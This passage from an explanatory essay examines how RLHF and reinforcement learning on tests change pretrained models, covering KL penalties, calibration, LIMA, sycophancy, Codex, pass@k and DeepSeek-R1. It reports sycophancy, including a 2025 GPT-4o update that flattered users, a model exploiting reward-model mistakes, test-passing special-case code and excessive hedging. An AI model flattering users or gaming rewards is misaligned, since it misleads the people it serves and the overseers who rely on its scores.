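| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The final InstructGPT models used this mixture, so OpenAI never entirely stopped training them to predict text. The mixture only partly reversed the losses from RLHF. Without examples in the prompt, the DROP score fell from 27.5 to 13.1 with RLHF alone and recovered to 15.2 with the mixture.

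The researchers also tried a stronger penalty to keep the model close to where it started. On the small model, they measured the distance from the original GPT-3 and raised β to 100 times its usual value. This did not fully restore the lost scores, and the reward fell sharply. The scores may not have fully recovered because the penalty applies only to answers the model writes to customers' prompts. Few of those prompts ask for translations from French, so the penalty does little to protect that ability, while the pretraining text covers it directly.

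### What the penalty implies

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) show in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that if this kind of training succeeded completely without the KL penalty, the model would always give the single best-scoring answer, because that maximizes average reward. This would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Researchers had seen milder versions of this in practice, with models that became repetitive and less fluent.

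With the penalty, the objective for a given prompt is

average reward − β × KL(π, π₀)

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π/π₀) over the model's own answers. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability and positive otherwise. The model that maximises this objective is

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof. Rearranging the definition of π* gives r(y) in terms of π*, π₀ and Z, and substituting this into the objective turns it into

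β × log Z − β × KL(π, π*)

The first part is the same for every model, and the second is largest when KL(π, π*) is zero, which happens only when π equals π*.

The formula says that ideal RLHF takes the starting model's probabilities and reweights them. Suppose that a model gives a poor answer a probability of 0.9 and a good one 0.1, with rewards of 0 and 1, and that β is 0.25. The poor answer gets a weight of 0.9 × e⁰ = 0.9. The good answer gets 0.1 × e⁴, or about 5.46. Dividing each by their sum, 6.36, gives 0.14 and 0.86. The outcome depends heavily on β:

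| β | Poor answer | Good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| 0.1 | 0.0004 | 0.9996 |

An answer that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero whatever its reward, because zero times any number is zero. This is Bayes' rule again, with the starting model as the prior P(output) and the reward as the evidence. On this account, RLHF selects the answers people like from those the model could already give.

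Korbak and colleagues conclude that staying close to a target distribution explains the success of RLHF better than maximising reward does, and that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for RLHF. Their account is also relevant to whether a chat model is still a predictor, which Piper and her critic disagreed about. On this account, an ideal RLHF model is the original predictor with its odds changed, although in the example above the change is enough to reverse its usual behaviour.

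The zero means less than it may seem to, because a language model's softmax never gives any token a probability of exactly zero, so the formula forbids no answer outright. In practice, it rules out answers so unlikely that the reward can't make up the difference and the model never writes them during training.

Reweighting can also turn a useless ability into a useful one. If a task takes 20 steps and a model gets each right half the time, it completes the whole task about once in a million attempts. Raising the accuracy of each step to 95% raises the success rate for the whole task to 36%. We could call this selection, because the model could already do each step, but a user would reasonably call it a new ability.

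The formula treats the answers to each prompt as a fixed list, with a reward for each answer. In a real network, though, many prompts share the same weights. Training on English prompts therefore also changes the network's behaviour on French ones, as it did with InstructGPT, and the formula cannot predict how.

Real training also usually stops far from the ideal. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, one point of reward would multiply an answer's odds by e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹, which would leave little of the original distribution. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping once the model has moved a certain distance. The formula therefore describes the direction of training better than it describes the resulting model.

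### Exam scores before and after

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) tests whether RLHF adds ability by comparing the same model before and after it on multiple-choice questions from exams written for people. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%, though scores rose on some exams and fell on others. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's ability on exams came mainly from pretraining.

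This comparison is good evidence because it doesn't depend on the base model following instructions, which usually puts base models at a disadvantage. The prompt contained worked solutions to similar questions, so the base model could answer by continuing the pattern. But the comparison covers only multiple-choice questions, because OpenAI gave the essays and other free-response questions only to the RLHF model.

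TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, gave a different result. The base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5, and RLHF improved its score considerably. One question asks whether you can teach an old dog new tricks, and the tempting wrong answer is that you can't, as the proverb says. As with the ciphers, pretraining favours a familiar phrase, and here human feedback made the model less likely to repeat it.

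RLHF also made GPT-4 less well calibrated. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers it gives a 70% probability are right. The base model was close to this on a large set of multiple-choice questions, and the RLHF model was much further from it. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, describes worse calibration as a general risk of RLHF.

OpenAI does not explain the change, but the two objectives suggest a reason. The cross-entropy loss is lowest when a model's probabilities match the true frequencies, so pretraining directly encourages calibration. Contractors see the model's answer but not the probability it assigned, so the reward has no comparable effect. Suppose a model divides its probability 70 to 30 between two options, and the more likely option receives half a point more reward. With β at 0.25, training multiplies that option's odds by e², and the split becomes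 about 95 to 5. If the option is still right only 70% of the time, the model has become overconfident.

### A thousand examples, or three

If post-training mostly brings out abilities a model already has, a small amount should be enough. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which style and format to use with people. To test this, they fine-tuned LLaMA, a base model from Meta with 65 billion weights, on only 1,000 pairs of prompts and answers, without reinforcement learning. They took 750 of the pairs from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow and wrote most of the others themselves.

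On 300 new prompts, people judged LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases and preferred GPT-4's in the other 57%. Against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, they judged LIMA's answer at least as good in 65% of cases. The models also had different pretraining, so it is hard to say what LIMA's win over DaVinci003 shows about RLHF.

The comparison with Alpaca is cleaner, since Zhou and colleagues built their version of it from the same 65-billion-weight model. They trained it on 52,000 examples, and people still tended to prefer LIMA, which suggests that the care taken over the examples mattered more than their number. LIMA could also hold a conversation although its training data contained none, and adding 30 sample conversations greatly improved this ability. It was weaker on safety. With 13 training examples of how to handle harmful requests, it responded safely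 to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts and tended to miss harmful intentions that the user had not stated.

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) turned base models into assistants without further training. Its method puts instructions and as few as three sample conversations before the user's request, then lets the base model continue. The paper reports that this made the base versions of Mistral-7b and Llama-2-70b better assistants than their fine-tuned versions. Because no weights changed, the base models already had the abilities they showed in these tests. GPT-3 had also improved with a good prompt, but it still lost to InstructGPT 71% of the time. Later base models may have been easier to prompt, or the fine-tuned models in the 2023 comparison may have been easier to beat.

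Both studies judged answers mainly by how good they seemed as replies to ordinary requests. If much of what judges notice is style, teaching style will close much of the gap, and the results don't show whether harder abilities also come entirely from pretraining. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) makes the related criticism that, although superficial methods can achieve a degree of alignment, this neither confirms the hypothesis nor measures how much of alignment is superficial.

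*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) objects that nobody has precisely defined "knowledge", "capabilities" or "formats". It also observes that supporters have used three different kinds of evidence: that a few examples are enough, that changing a few weights is enough, and that a prompt is enough. A model could meet one of these standards and fail another. The paper proposes a more precise definition based on algorithmic information theory, which measures how complicated something is by the length of the shortest program that produces it.

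LIMA's training set had about 750,000 tokens, and a prompt with three examples is far shorter. Neither could contain a working knowledge of French, law and cookery, so a model that shows all of these after so little text must have had them already. This argument is much weaker for the long reinforcement learning that developers now run on problems with checkable answers, where the evidence comes mostly from mathematics and programming.

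### Wider use, less variety

Supervised fine-tuning and RLHF can both turn a base model into an assistant, but they have different side effects. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared them on summarising and following instructions. RLHF did better than supervised fine-tuning on new inputs, especially those least like the training data, but its output was much less varied.

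Their first finding fits InstructGPT's success with rare languages and is some evidence against the idea that feedback teaches only a narrow set of replies. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) adds some theory. It proves that under certain conditions the gap between a model's performance on its training data and on new data shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the amount of training data, so halving the guaranteed gap takes four times as much data. Such theorems usually concern new examples from the same source, and this one assumes a linear reward model, so it doesn't explain why feedback in English should help in French.

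The loss of variety follows from the reweighting formula. Suppose a model knows ten jokes and tells each 10% of the time, and people prefer one of them by 0.1 points of reward. By the reward model's formula, they would choose it over any other joke 52.5% of the time. The ideal model would tell that joke 14% of the time with β at 0.25, and 94% of the time with β at 0.02.

Korbak and colleagues credit the penalty with preserving variety, and it does so compared with having no penalty at all. But this depends on β being large in relation to the differences in reward. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) argue that common settings fail this condition, in a paper whose title says that such training "Is Designed to Mode Collapse". (A mode here is one of the distinct kinds of answer a model could give.)

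Less variety hardly matters when a user wants help with arithmetic, but it matters a good deal to a novelist looking for ideas. It also makes a chat model a worse model of people in general. A base model's probabilities reflect the variety in how people write, whereas training on one average reward moves a model towards the kind of answer that raters prefer in most comparisons.

### Approval as a target

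In practice, training on human feedback targets a particular group's judgement of a particular answer. This is narrower than human approval in general, which looks like a much broader target than the next token because people can approve of a poem, a proof or a recipe. Ouyang and colleagues say they aligned InstructGPT with their contractors, their own instructions to those contractors and their customers' prompts, not with human values at large. Of the 19 contractors who answered a survey, about three quarters were under 35, and most came from the United States or Southeast Asia. Because of cost, most comparisons were each judged by only one person.

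InstructGPT hedged too much, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect this is because they told contractors to reward answers that admitted uncertainty. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome. It also accepted false assumptions. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it replied that there were many theories. The researchers attribute this to a shortage of questions with false assumptions in the training data.

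Mistakes that people can't see are harder to fix. If a right answer and a wrong one look equally good to the contractors, they receive the same reward, so under the formula their relative odds stay the same as after pretraining. If the wrong answer sounds better, training makes it more likely. More optimisation doesn't help with this. *Conditioning Predictive Models* cites experiments in which a penalty let models gain more reward for the same distance from the starting model, but without improving the quality that the reward was supposed to measure.

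The best-known result of this problem is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that people were more likely to prefer an answer when it matched the user's stated views. People and reward models also sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. Training on these preferences therefore rewards a model for agreeing with users.

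This went wrong on a large scale in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. Users soon complained that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The update had done well in standard evaluations, and the users who tried it in advance seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

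The episode shows that approval can be a narrow objective even for a model that can do many tasks. GPT-4o could still translate, write and program after the update, but users had pressed the thumbs-up for individual replies, and a reply can please someone at the time and still be bad advice. The episode doesn't show that all human feedback leads to flattery, since OpenAI said another reward had been restraining flattery, and ordinary users' ratings are a cruder signal than trained contractors' rankings.

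## Programming: from predicting code to passing tests

Programming is a good skill to follow through the stages of training because a computer can often check whether a program works by running it, whereas a human rater may like a bad answer. A model can learn to program by predicting code from the web, by imitating correct solutions, and by earning a reward when its own programs pass tests.

### The same objective with more code

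GPT-3 could write simple Python functions, but not reliably. OpenAI improved on it by continuing next-token training on 159 gigabytes of Python files from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced the resulting model, Codex. A version of Codex powered GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as programmers type.

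To test it, they wrote 164 new problems by hand, called HumanEval, because GitHub already contained solutions to many published ones. Each problem gives the name of a function and a description in English, and the model has to write the function. A computer then runs the function on an average of 7.7 tests, and the answer counts only if it passes them all.

Running the code is a better check than comparing it with a reference solution. Suppose the task is to return the last digit of a positive whole number n, and the reference uses the remainder after dividing by 10:

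| Program | Similarity to the reference | Passes the tests |
|---|---|---|
| `return n % 10` | Identical | Yes |
| `return int(str(n)[-1])` | Low | Yes |
| `return n // 10` | One symbol differs | No |

Chen and colleagues found the same problem in practice. Codex's wrong programs often scored higher than its correct ones on BLEU, a measure of similarity used to evaluate translations.

GPT-3 solved none of the HumanEval problems. The models below had all trained on code:

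| Model | Weights | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (8% of its training text was GitHub code) | 6 billion | 11.6% | 27.7% |
| Codex | 300 million | 13.2% | 36.3% |
| Codex | 12 billion | 28.8% | 72.3% |
| Codex-S | 12 billion | 37.7% | 77.5% |

The small Codex did better than GPT-J, which had 20 times as many weights. Codex-S was trained further on functions that passed their tests, taken from programming contests and open-source projects. This step also used the next-token loss, so all the progress from 0% to 37.7% came from changing the text the models were trained to predict.

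Chen and colleagues had expected GPT-3's knowledge of English to help, since the problems are written in English. But models that started from GPT-3's weights were no better at programming in the end than models that started from scratch, although they learned faster. The researchers suggest that the code dataset may have been so large that the starting weights made no difference. Code files also contain many comments in English, so the models that started from scratch were trained on some English too.

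Codex still programmed poorly in 2021. It had trained on hundreds of millions of lines of code, far more than anyone reads in a career, yet the researchers expected a strong student who had taken an introductory course to solve more of the problems than Codex did. Codex also had trouble combining simple operations. On tasks built from steps such as "convert the string to lowercase" and "remove every third character", each extra step cut its success rate by a factor of two to three. At that rate, going from two steps to seven would cut it by a factor of between 32 and 243, though a person who can program two such steps in a row can usually program seven.

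### What pass@k measures

The last column of the table gives pass@100. In general, pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled programs passes the tests. To estimate it for one problem, researchers generate n programs, count the number c that pass, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs out of n. Suppose a model writes five programs and two of them pass. There are ten possible pairs, and three contain only failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 3/10, or 70%. Pass@1 is 2/5, or 40%. The simpler calculation 1 − 0.6² gives 64%, which is too low because it allows a pair to contain the same program twice. Chen and colleagues generated 200 programs for each problem and averaged the results over all the problems.

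A high pass@100 is most useful to someone who can recognise the right program. When Codex-S generates 100 programs for each problem, at least one passes the tests on 77.5% of the problems. A user who has no tests and picks the program with the highest average log-probability per token solves 44.5%. A single attempt solves 37.7%, so the model's probabilities contain some information about which programs work, but much less than the tests do.

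Choosing among programs with even a few tests can greatly increase the share of problems a model solves. On a collection of harder problems called APPS, Codex solved 4.1% of the introductory ones in a single attempt. When the researchers generated 1,000 programs for each problem and chose one that passed the three examples in the problem description, it solved 22.8%. On competition problems, the same method raised the figure from 0.02% to 3.0%.

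### Copying the user's bugs

A next-token predictor should write bad code when bad code is likely to come next. Chen and colleagues tested this by putting three example problems with solutions before each HumanEval problem. The solutions were either all correct or all contained subtle bugs, such as counting one item too many. Codex wrote worse programs after the buggy examples, and the gap was wider for larger models. Instructing it to write correct code even if the earlier code contained bugs helped only a little.

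Chen and colleagues call this a failure of alignment, not ability, because the same model wrote better code after good examples. Another possibility is that the bugs confused the model, as strange opening moves may have confused the chess model that Carlini tested. Chen and colleagues think this is unlikely to be a large factor, because GitHub is full of code with such mistakes. The gap also grew with model size, which supports their reading, because a larger model is generally harder to confuse but better at detecting what kind of programmer wrote the code it is continuing.

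The example shows how prediction can be the wrong target even when the model has learned the skill. A user with a bug wants help removing it, but the loss rewards the model for matching it. Chen and colleagues suggested training on better code or on human feedback. They also suggested automated tests could help supply the reward, and developers later did something similar.

### Does code help with anything else?

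Training a model to predict code can also improve its performance on tasks other than programming. *To Code, or Not To Code?* (Aryabumi, Su et al., 2024) compared models pretrained with and without code. The best mixtures raised scores by up to 8.2% on reasoning in ordinary language and 4.2% on world knowledge. The models' open-ended answers were rated better up to 6.6% more often by a judge model, and their programming scores were up to 12 times as high.

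These increases are relative, so a model that scored 50 on the reasoning tests would rise to about 54. The general benefit is small compared with the benefit for programming. The quality of the code also mattered. VentureBeat's *Code in pre-training data improves LLMs performance at non-coding tasks* reports that the researchers got a significant improvement by adding artificial code, made by generating Python solutions to stated problems and verifying them. The models had between 470 million and 2.8 billion weights, because larger ones were too expensive to train repeatedly. The researchers expect the findings to hold for larger models, but some current models have hundreds of times as many weights.

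Other experiments mostly support the idea that training on code helps with reasoning. *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* (2023) compared two models with 2.6 billion weights, and the one trained on a mixture of text and code did better on most reasoning tasks, few of which involved programming. *MobileLLM-R1* (2025) left out one dataset at a time when training small models and measured how well they predicted text about code, mathematics and general knowledge. Including a large collection of code improved predictions of mathematics more than including a collection of mathematical web pages improved predictions of code.

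*How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024) found that a higher proportion of code helped with mathematics and with tasks whose output has a formal structure, but could harm performance on tasks that depend on grammar or knowledge of the world. Code may displace text that would teach a model grammar and facts. Its effect on knowledge may also depend on the mixture of training data, since Aryabumi and colleagues found that code improved performance on knowledge tasks.

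It's also unclear which feature of code is responsible. Programs break a problem into steps and keep track of changing values, and *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) cites several studies that credit this structure. If they're right, other structured text should help too, and the title of *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) points to "structured reasoning signals beyond pure code". Either way, the results fit Ruis and colleagues' finding that code was unusually influential for several kinds of mathematical question. Training a model to predict one kind of text can improve its performance on another, though the improvement is largest where the two have something in common.

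### Rewarding programs that pass

In reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, the model writes its own programs and learns from the results of running them. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes one widely used version in detail. It trains on mathematics and other subjects too, but for a programming problem it works as follows:

1. The model writes 16 answers to the same problem. Each contains some reasoning and then a program.
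2. A computer runs every program on a set of tests. In the simplest case, a program that passes them all gets a reward of 1 and any other gets 0.
3. The algorithm compares each reward with the others in the group. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.
4. The algorithm raises the probability of every token in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it in answers with a negative one. A limit on the size of each change keeps the training stable.
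5. The process starts again with other problems and the slightly altered model.

The advantage makes rare successes count for more:

| Programs that pass, out of 16 | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 12 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 16 | 0 | none |

If all 16 programs fail or all 16 pass, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the problem. Training therefore works best on problems that the model sometimes solves.

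Rewarding code for passing tests differs from next-token prediction because nobody supplies the correct next token. If the training text contains `n % 10`, the next-token loss penalises any probability the model gives to `int(str(n)[-1])`, even though both programs work. A test-based reward scores both programs the same, and scores `n // 10` as a complete failure, however similar it looks to `n % 10`.

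The disadvantage of training on tests is that the model gets very little information. In pretraining, it gets the correct next token at every position, but here it may write 10,000 tokens and learn only whether the result passed, which is at most one bit. The algorithm doesn't identify which tokens led to the pass, so it also reinforces irrelevant remarks and mistaken steps in an answer that passes. Over many answers, the useful steps should appear more often in those that pass than in those that fail.

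The test results also provide the information missing from Bender and Koller's Java example, because the model's own code is run and the reward depends on the result. This partly meets Sutton's demand that a system learn from the consequences of its actions, but those consequences are confined to a computer and the weights stop changing when training ends.

However, tests can be wrong or incomplete. If the only tests for the last-digit problem are 27 and 135, a program that only handles those two numbers, returning 7 for 27 and 5 for 135, will pass. To address this for part of its data, DeepSeek had a language model write programs that generate test cases. DeepSeek then discarded the cases that known correct programs failed and kept those that known incorrect programs failed.

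### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek first applied this training to a base model with 671 billion weights, without showing it any demonstrations. The result, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, solved 77.9% of the problems in a mathematics competition for school students, up from 15.6% before training. The training took 10,400 steps, and the model generated 512 answers in each, about 5.3 million in total. Its answers gradually became longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried alternative approaches, although DeepSeek rewarded only correct results in the right format.

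The behaviour had some basis in the pretraining data. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that this data contained a great deal of mathematics and code, and that some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. The base model had therefore seen many examples of reasoning. DeepSeek says that this let it produce plausible candidates, and reinforcement learning could then select the good ones.

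R1-Zero was also narrow in some respects. It mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning and was weak at writing and general questions. DeepSeek therefore built R1 in several stages, starting again from the base model. The table shows how its programming scores changed. Codeforces is a programming contest site that uses an Elo-style rating. SWE-bench Verified consists of real problems in existing software, and Aider-Polyglot tests code editing in several programming languages.

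| Stage | Codeforces rating | SWE-bench Verified | Aider-Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | 1444 | 43.2% | 12.2% |
| Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples | 1534 | 39.6% | 6.7% |
| Then reinforcement learning on reasoning | 1687 | 44.6% | 25.6% |
| Then fine-tuning on broader data | 1746 | 45.6% | 44.8% |
| Then final reinforcement learning (R1) | 2029 | 49.2% | 53.3% |

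Each kind of training helped most with the tasks it resembled. Fine-tuning on examples produced the largest gain on Aider-Polyglot, and DeepSeek attributes this gain partly to new software engineering data. SWE-bench scores changed much less than contest ratings. DeepSeek explains that it had not used much reinforcement learning on software engineering tasks because testing changes to large projects takes a long time.

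For writing and other tasks without a reliable check, R1's final stage used reward models, as InstructGPT had. DeepSeek used them only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training with them led the model to exploit their mistakes. Developers can train against tests for much longer, which is a large part of why programming and mathematics have advanced faster than skills that only people can judge.

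### OpenAI's contest programmers

OpenAI reported much larger gains in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). On simulated Codeforces contests, GPT-4o had a rating of 808, above 11% of human competitors. The reasoning model o1, trained with reinforcement learning, reached 1673, above 89%. An early version of o3, which had much more of this training, reached 2724, above 99.8%. The contests took place after the models' training data cut-off. OpenAI doesn't say how else the models differed, so we can't credit reinforcement learning with the entire gain.

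The paper also compares skills people built into a system with skills a model learned. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students, OpenAI trained a version of o1 further on programming and gave it a hand-designed selection procedure. The system wrote 10,000 programs for each part of a problem, ran them on test inputs it had generated, grouped those with the same outputs, and ranked the groups. It scored 213 points with the 50 submissions per problem that the rules allowed, whereas 50 chosen at random would have scored 156.

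Later, o3 scored 395.64 on the same problems without that procedure, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. When a solution was hard to check, o3 often wrote a slow but simple second program, ran both on small inputs and compared the results. It had learned to do part of what OpenAI's engineers had designed for the earlier system. OpenAI still gave it some help by generating 1,024 answers per problem and submitting the 50 on which o3 had done the most computation.

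The older system would also have won a gold medal, with 362.14 points, if it could have submitted all 10,000 programs. It was already producing the right programs but could not identify them. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025), Samadi, Ficek and colleagues later reached gold-medal level on the 2025 contest with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. They generated many programs, grouped them by behaviour and ranked the groups. These results raise the possibility that reinforcement learning mostly helps a model produce on its first attempt the programs it could already produce if given a thousand attempts.

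### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by comparing models before and after reinforcement learning, with different numbers of attempts per problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of science and mathematics questions, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9 percentage points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts.

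An invented example shows how the lines can cross. The starting model solves an easy problem 20% of the time and a hard one 2% of the time. Training raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero.

| Attempts (k) | Starting model, average pass@k | Trained model, average pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 45% |
| 10 | 54% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

The trained model is much more useful to someone who wants one answer, but it can no longer solve the hard problem. Yue and colleagues saw this pattern during training. In one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. The trained models also solved almost no problems that the starting models couldn't, and on two competition problems the starting model gave the trained model's answers a high probability. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning makes existing lines of reasoning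 more likely but doesn't create new ones. We would expect the same from the reweighting account of RLHF.

Reduced variety explains only part of the loss. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its output was as varied as the starting model's, the trained model still did worse at large k. Generating 32 answers instead of 8 per problem during training helped slightly.

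They found a different result for distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate long reasoning written by a stronger one. A model with 7 billion weights distilled from DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every value of k. Distillation uses ordinary next-token prediction, so in this comparison predicting text gave the model new abilities, while reinforcement learning did not. But the text came from a much larger model that had itself gone through reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from this result where the abilities first arose.

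The programming experiments are weaker evidence about pretraining than the mathematical ones. Yue and colleagues started from base models for mathematics, but for programming they followed common practice and started from models that had already had post-training, including one trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. A further round of reinforcement learning didn't extend what these models could do, but some of their abilities may have come from the earlier post-training rather than from pretraining.

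### How pass@k can mislead

In mathematics, a model can reach the right number by luck. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, as in the competition that DeepSeek used, 1,000 random guesses will include it 63% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. Of the 25 hard school mathematics questions that the base model solved, 24 had at least one solution with sound reasoning. On the harder competition, five out of six did, excluding one unclear case. Guessing is much less of a problem in programming, because a random program will hardly ever pass a full set of tests.

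A more basic problem is that pass@k depends on k, and no value of k marks the limit of a model's ability. With enough attempts, a program that picks tokens at random would solve every problem. Yue and colleagues reply that their base models succeeded within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which is a practical number to run. That is a fair standard for saying a base model could already solve a problem, but it is based on practicality, and a different limit on attempts could give a different answer.

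The same difficulty affects opposing claims that a model lacks an ability. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, 256 attempts will all fail 77% of the time. A researcher who sees no successes can conclude only that the ability is rare, if it exists.

For *ProRL* (2025), researchers at Nvidia trained a small reasoning model for much longer than usual and on a wider range of tasks. They report that it solved some problems on which the starting model failed in every attempt they allowed. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that training can take a model beyond what its base model can do, if it uses a curriculum that moves from easier problems to harder ones.

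The 20-step task that a model completes about once in a million attempts can again show how a curriculum could do this. In a group of 16 answers, all 16 will almost always be wrong, and the model will learn nothing from them. If easier problems first raise its accuracy on each step from 50% to 80%, it will complete the whole task 1.2% of the time. About one group in six will then contain a success, and the model can start to learn from the task. By the end, it may reliably solve problems that the base model would not have solved in any realistic number of attempts.

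*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) supports a similar conclusion. It used artificial problems so that the researchers knew exactly what the models had seen in pretraining. Reinforcement learning extended what the models could do only if pretraining had left room for improvement and the reinforcement learning problems were at the edge of the models' ability. It mostly made success more reliable on problems a model had already mastered.

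The evidence to late 2026 therefore doesn't support a general rule in either direction. Short training on familiar problems mostly makes the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find. Longer training on well-chosen problems can combine existing skills into solutions that the model had no practical chance of finding before. Both require a model with some initial ability, which the systems in this dispute got from predicting text.

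Some evidence suggests that practice with programs also helps with other tasks. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a model sets itself problems about code, solves them and learns from the results of running the code, without using any problems written by people. This raised the average mathematics score by 10.9 points for a general model with 7 billion weights and by 15.2 points for a version specialised in code. Models trained on existing programming problems with checkable rewards gained only 0.65 points on average. Chess training had little effect on mathematics. Reasoning about code may have more in common with mathematics than chess does, but the small gain from ordinary programming problems suggests that the choice of task also matters.

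### Reasoning about the next token

Text for next-token prediction is almost unlimited, whereas problems for training on tests are relatively scarce. Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, tried to combine the advantages of both methods. Their model reads part of a text, writes out its reasoning, and then predicts what comes next. It gets a reward of 1 if the prediction matches the text and 0 if it doesn't. The text supplies the right answer, as in pretraining, but the model has to discover the reasoning itself, as in reinforcement learning.

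The researchers started with a model with 14 billion weights that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1, and trained it on 4,428 mathematics problems with their solutions. Because many tokens are easy to guess, they kept only those that a smaller model could not predict confidently. On the hardest tokens in new texts, accuracy rose from 20.4% with ordinary prediction to 23.8% with reasoning. Before this training, the model was right only 1.4% of the time when it reasoned first, so it had to learn how to do this task.

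The training also improved problem solving. On 200 questions with checkable answers, the model scored 56.3%, compared with 51.2% for the starting model, and it kept its lead after both had further reinforcement learning (58.3% and 52.7%). A third model, given ordinary next-token training on the same mathematical text, fell to 10.7%. Dong and colleagues take this as evidence for their method, but the drop probably also reflects the form of the text, since polished solutions contain little of the long exploratory reasoning that the starting model relied on.

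Despite its name, the experiment started from an already trained model, and it covered only mathematical text. The method also takes a lot of compute, because the model writes eight long passages of reasoning for each token it predicts. The reward depends only on whether the prediction is right, so unlike the cross-entropy loss, it doesn't encourage the model to give accurate probabilities.

*RLP* (2025) replaces this all-or-nothing reward with one based on how much the reasoning improves the prediction. If a model gives the actual next token a probability of 1/8 without reasoning and 1/2 with it, the loss falls from 3 bits to 1, and the reward is the 2-bit difference. This method needs no separate checker and works on any text. Both methods make the two kinds of training harder to distinguish, because the criterion is still the next token but the model learns to reason before predicting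 it.

### Programming in 2026

HumanEval's short functions are no longer a good test of the best models, which now work on whole software projects. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Length here means the time a skilled person would need. Most of the tasks involve software. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put this figure at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, although a correction in March reduced its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. By May it had added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because too few of its tasks are long enough.

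A success rate of 50% is also well below what most employers would accept from a programmer. Models can work with 99% reliability for only a much shorter time. Tasks with a clear automatic check may also be easier for models than ordinary work, where people change their minds about what they want.

The tests themselves have become a problem. SWE-bench Verified, on which DeepSeek and OpenAI both reported progress, has 500 tasks that OpenAI had paid people to check. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, so a perfect programmer could have scored as low as 84%. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and said the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of programming ability.

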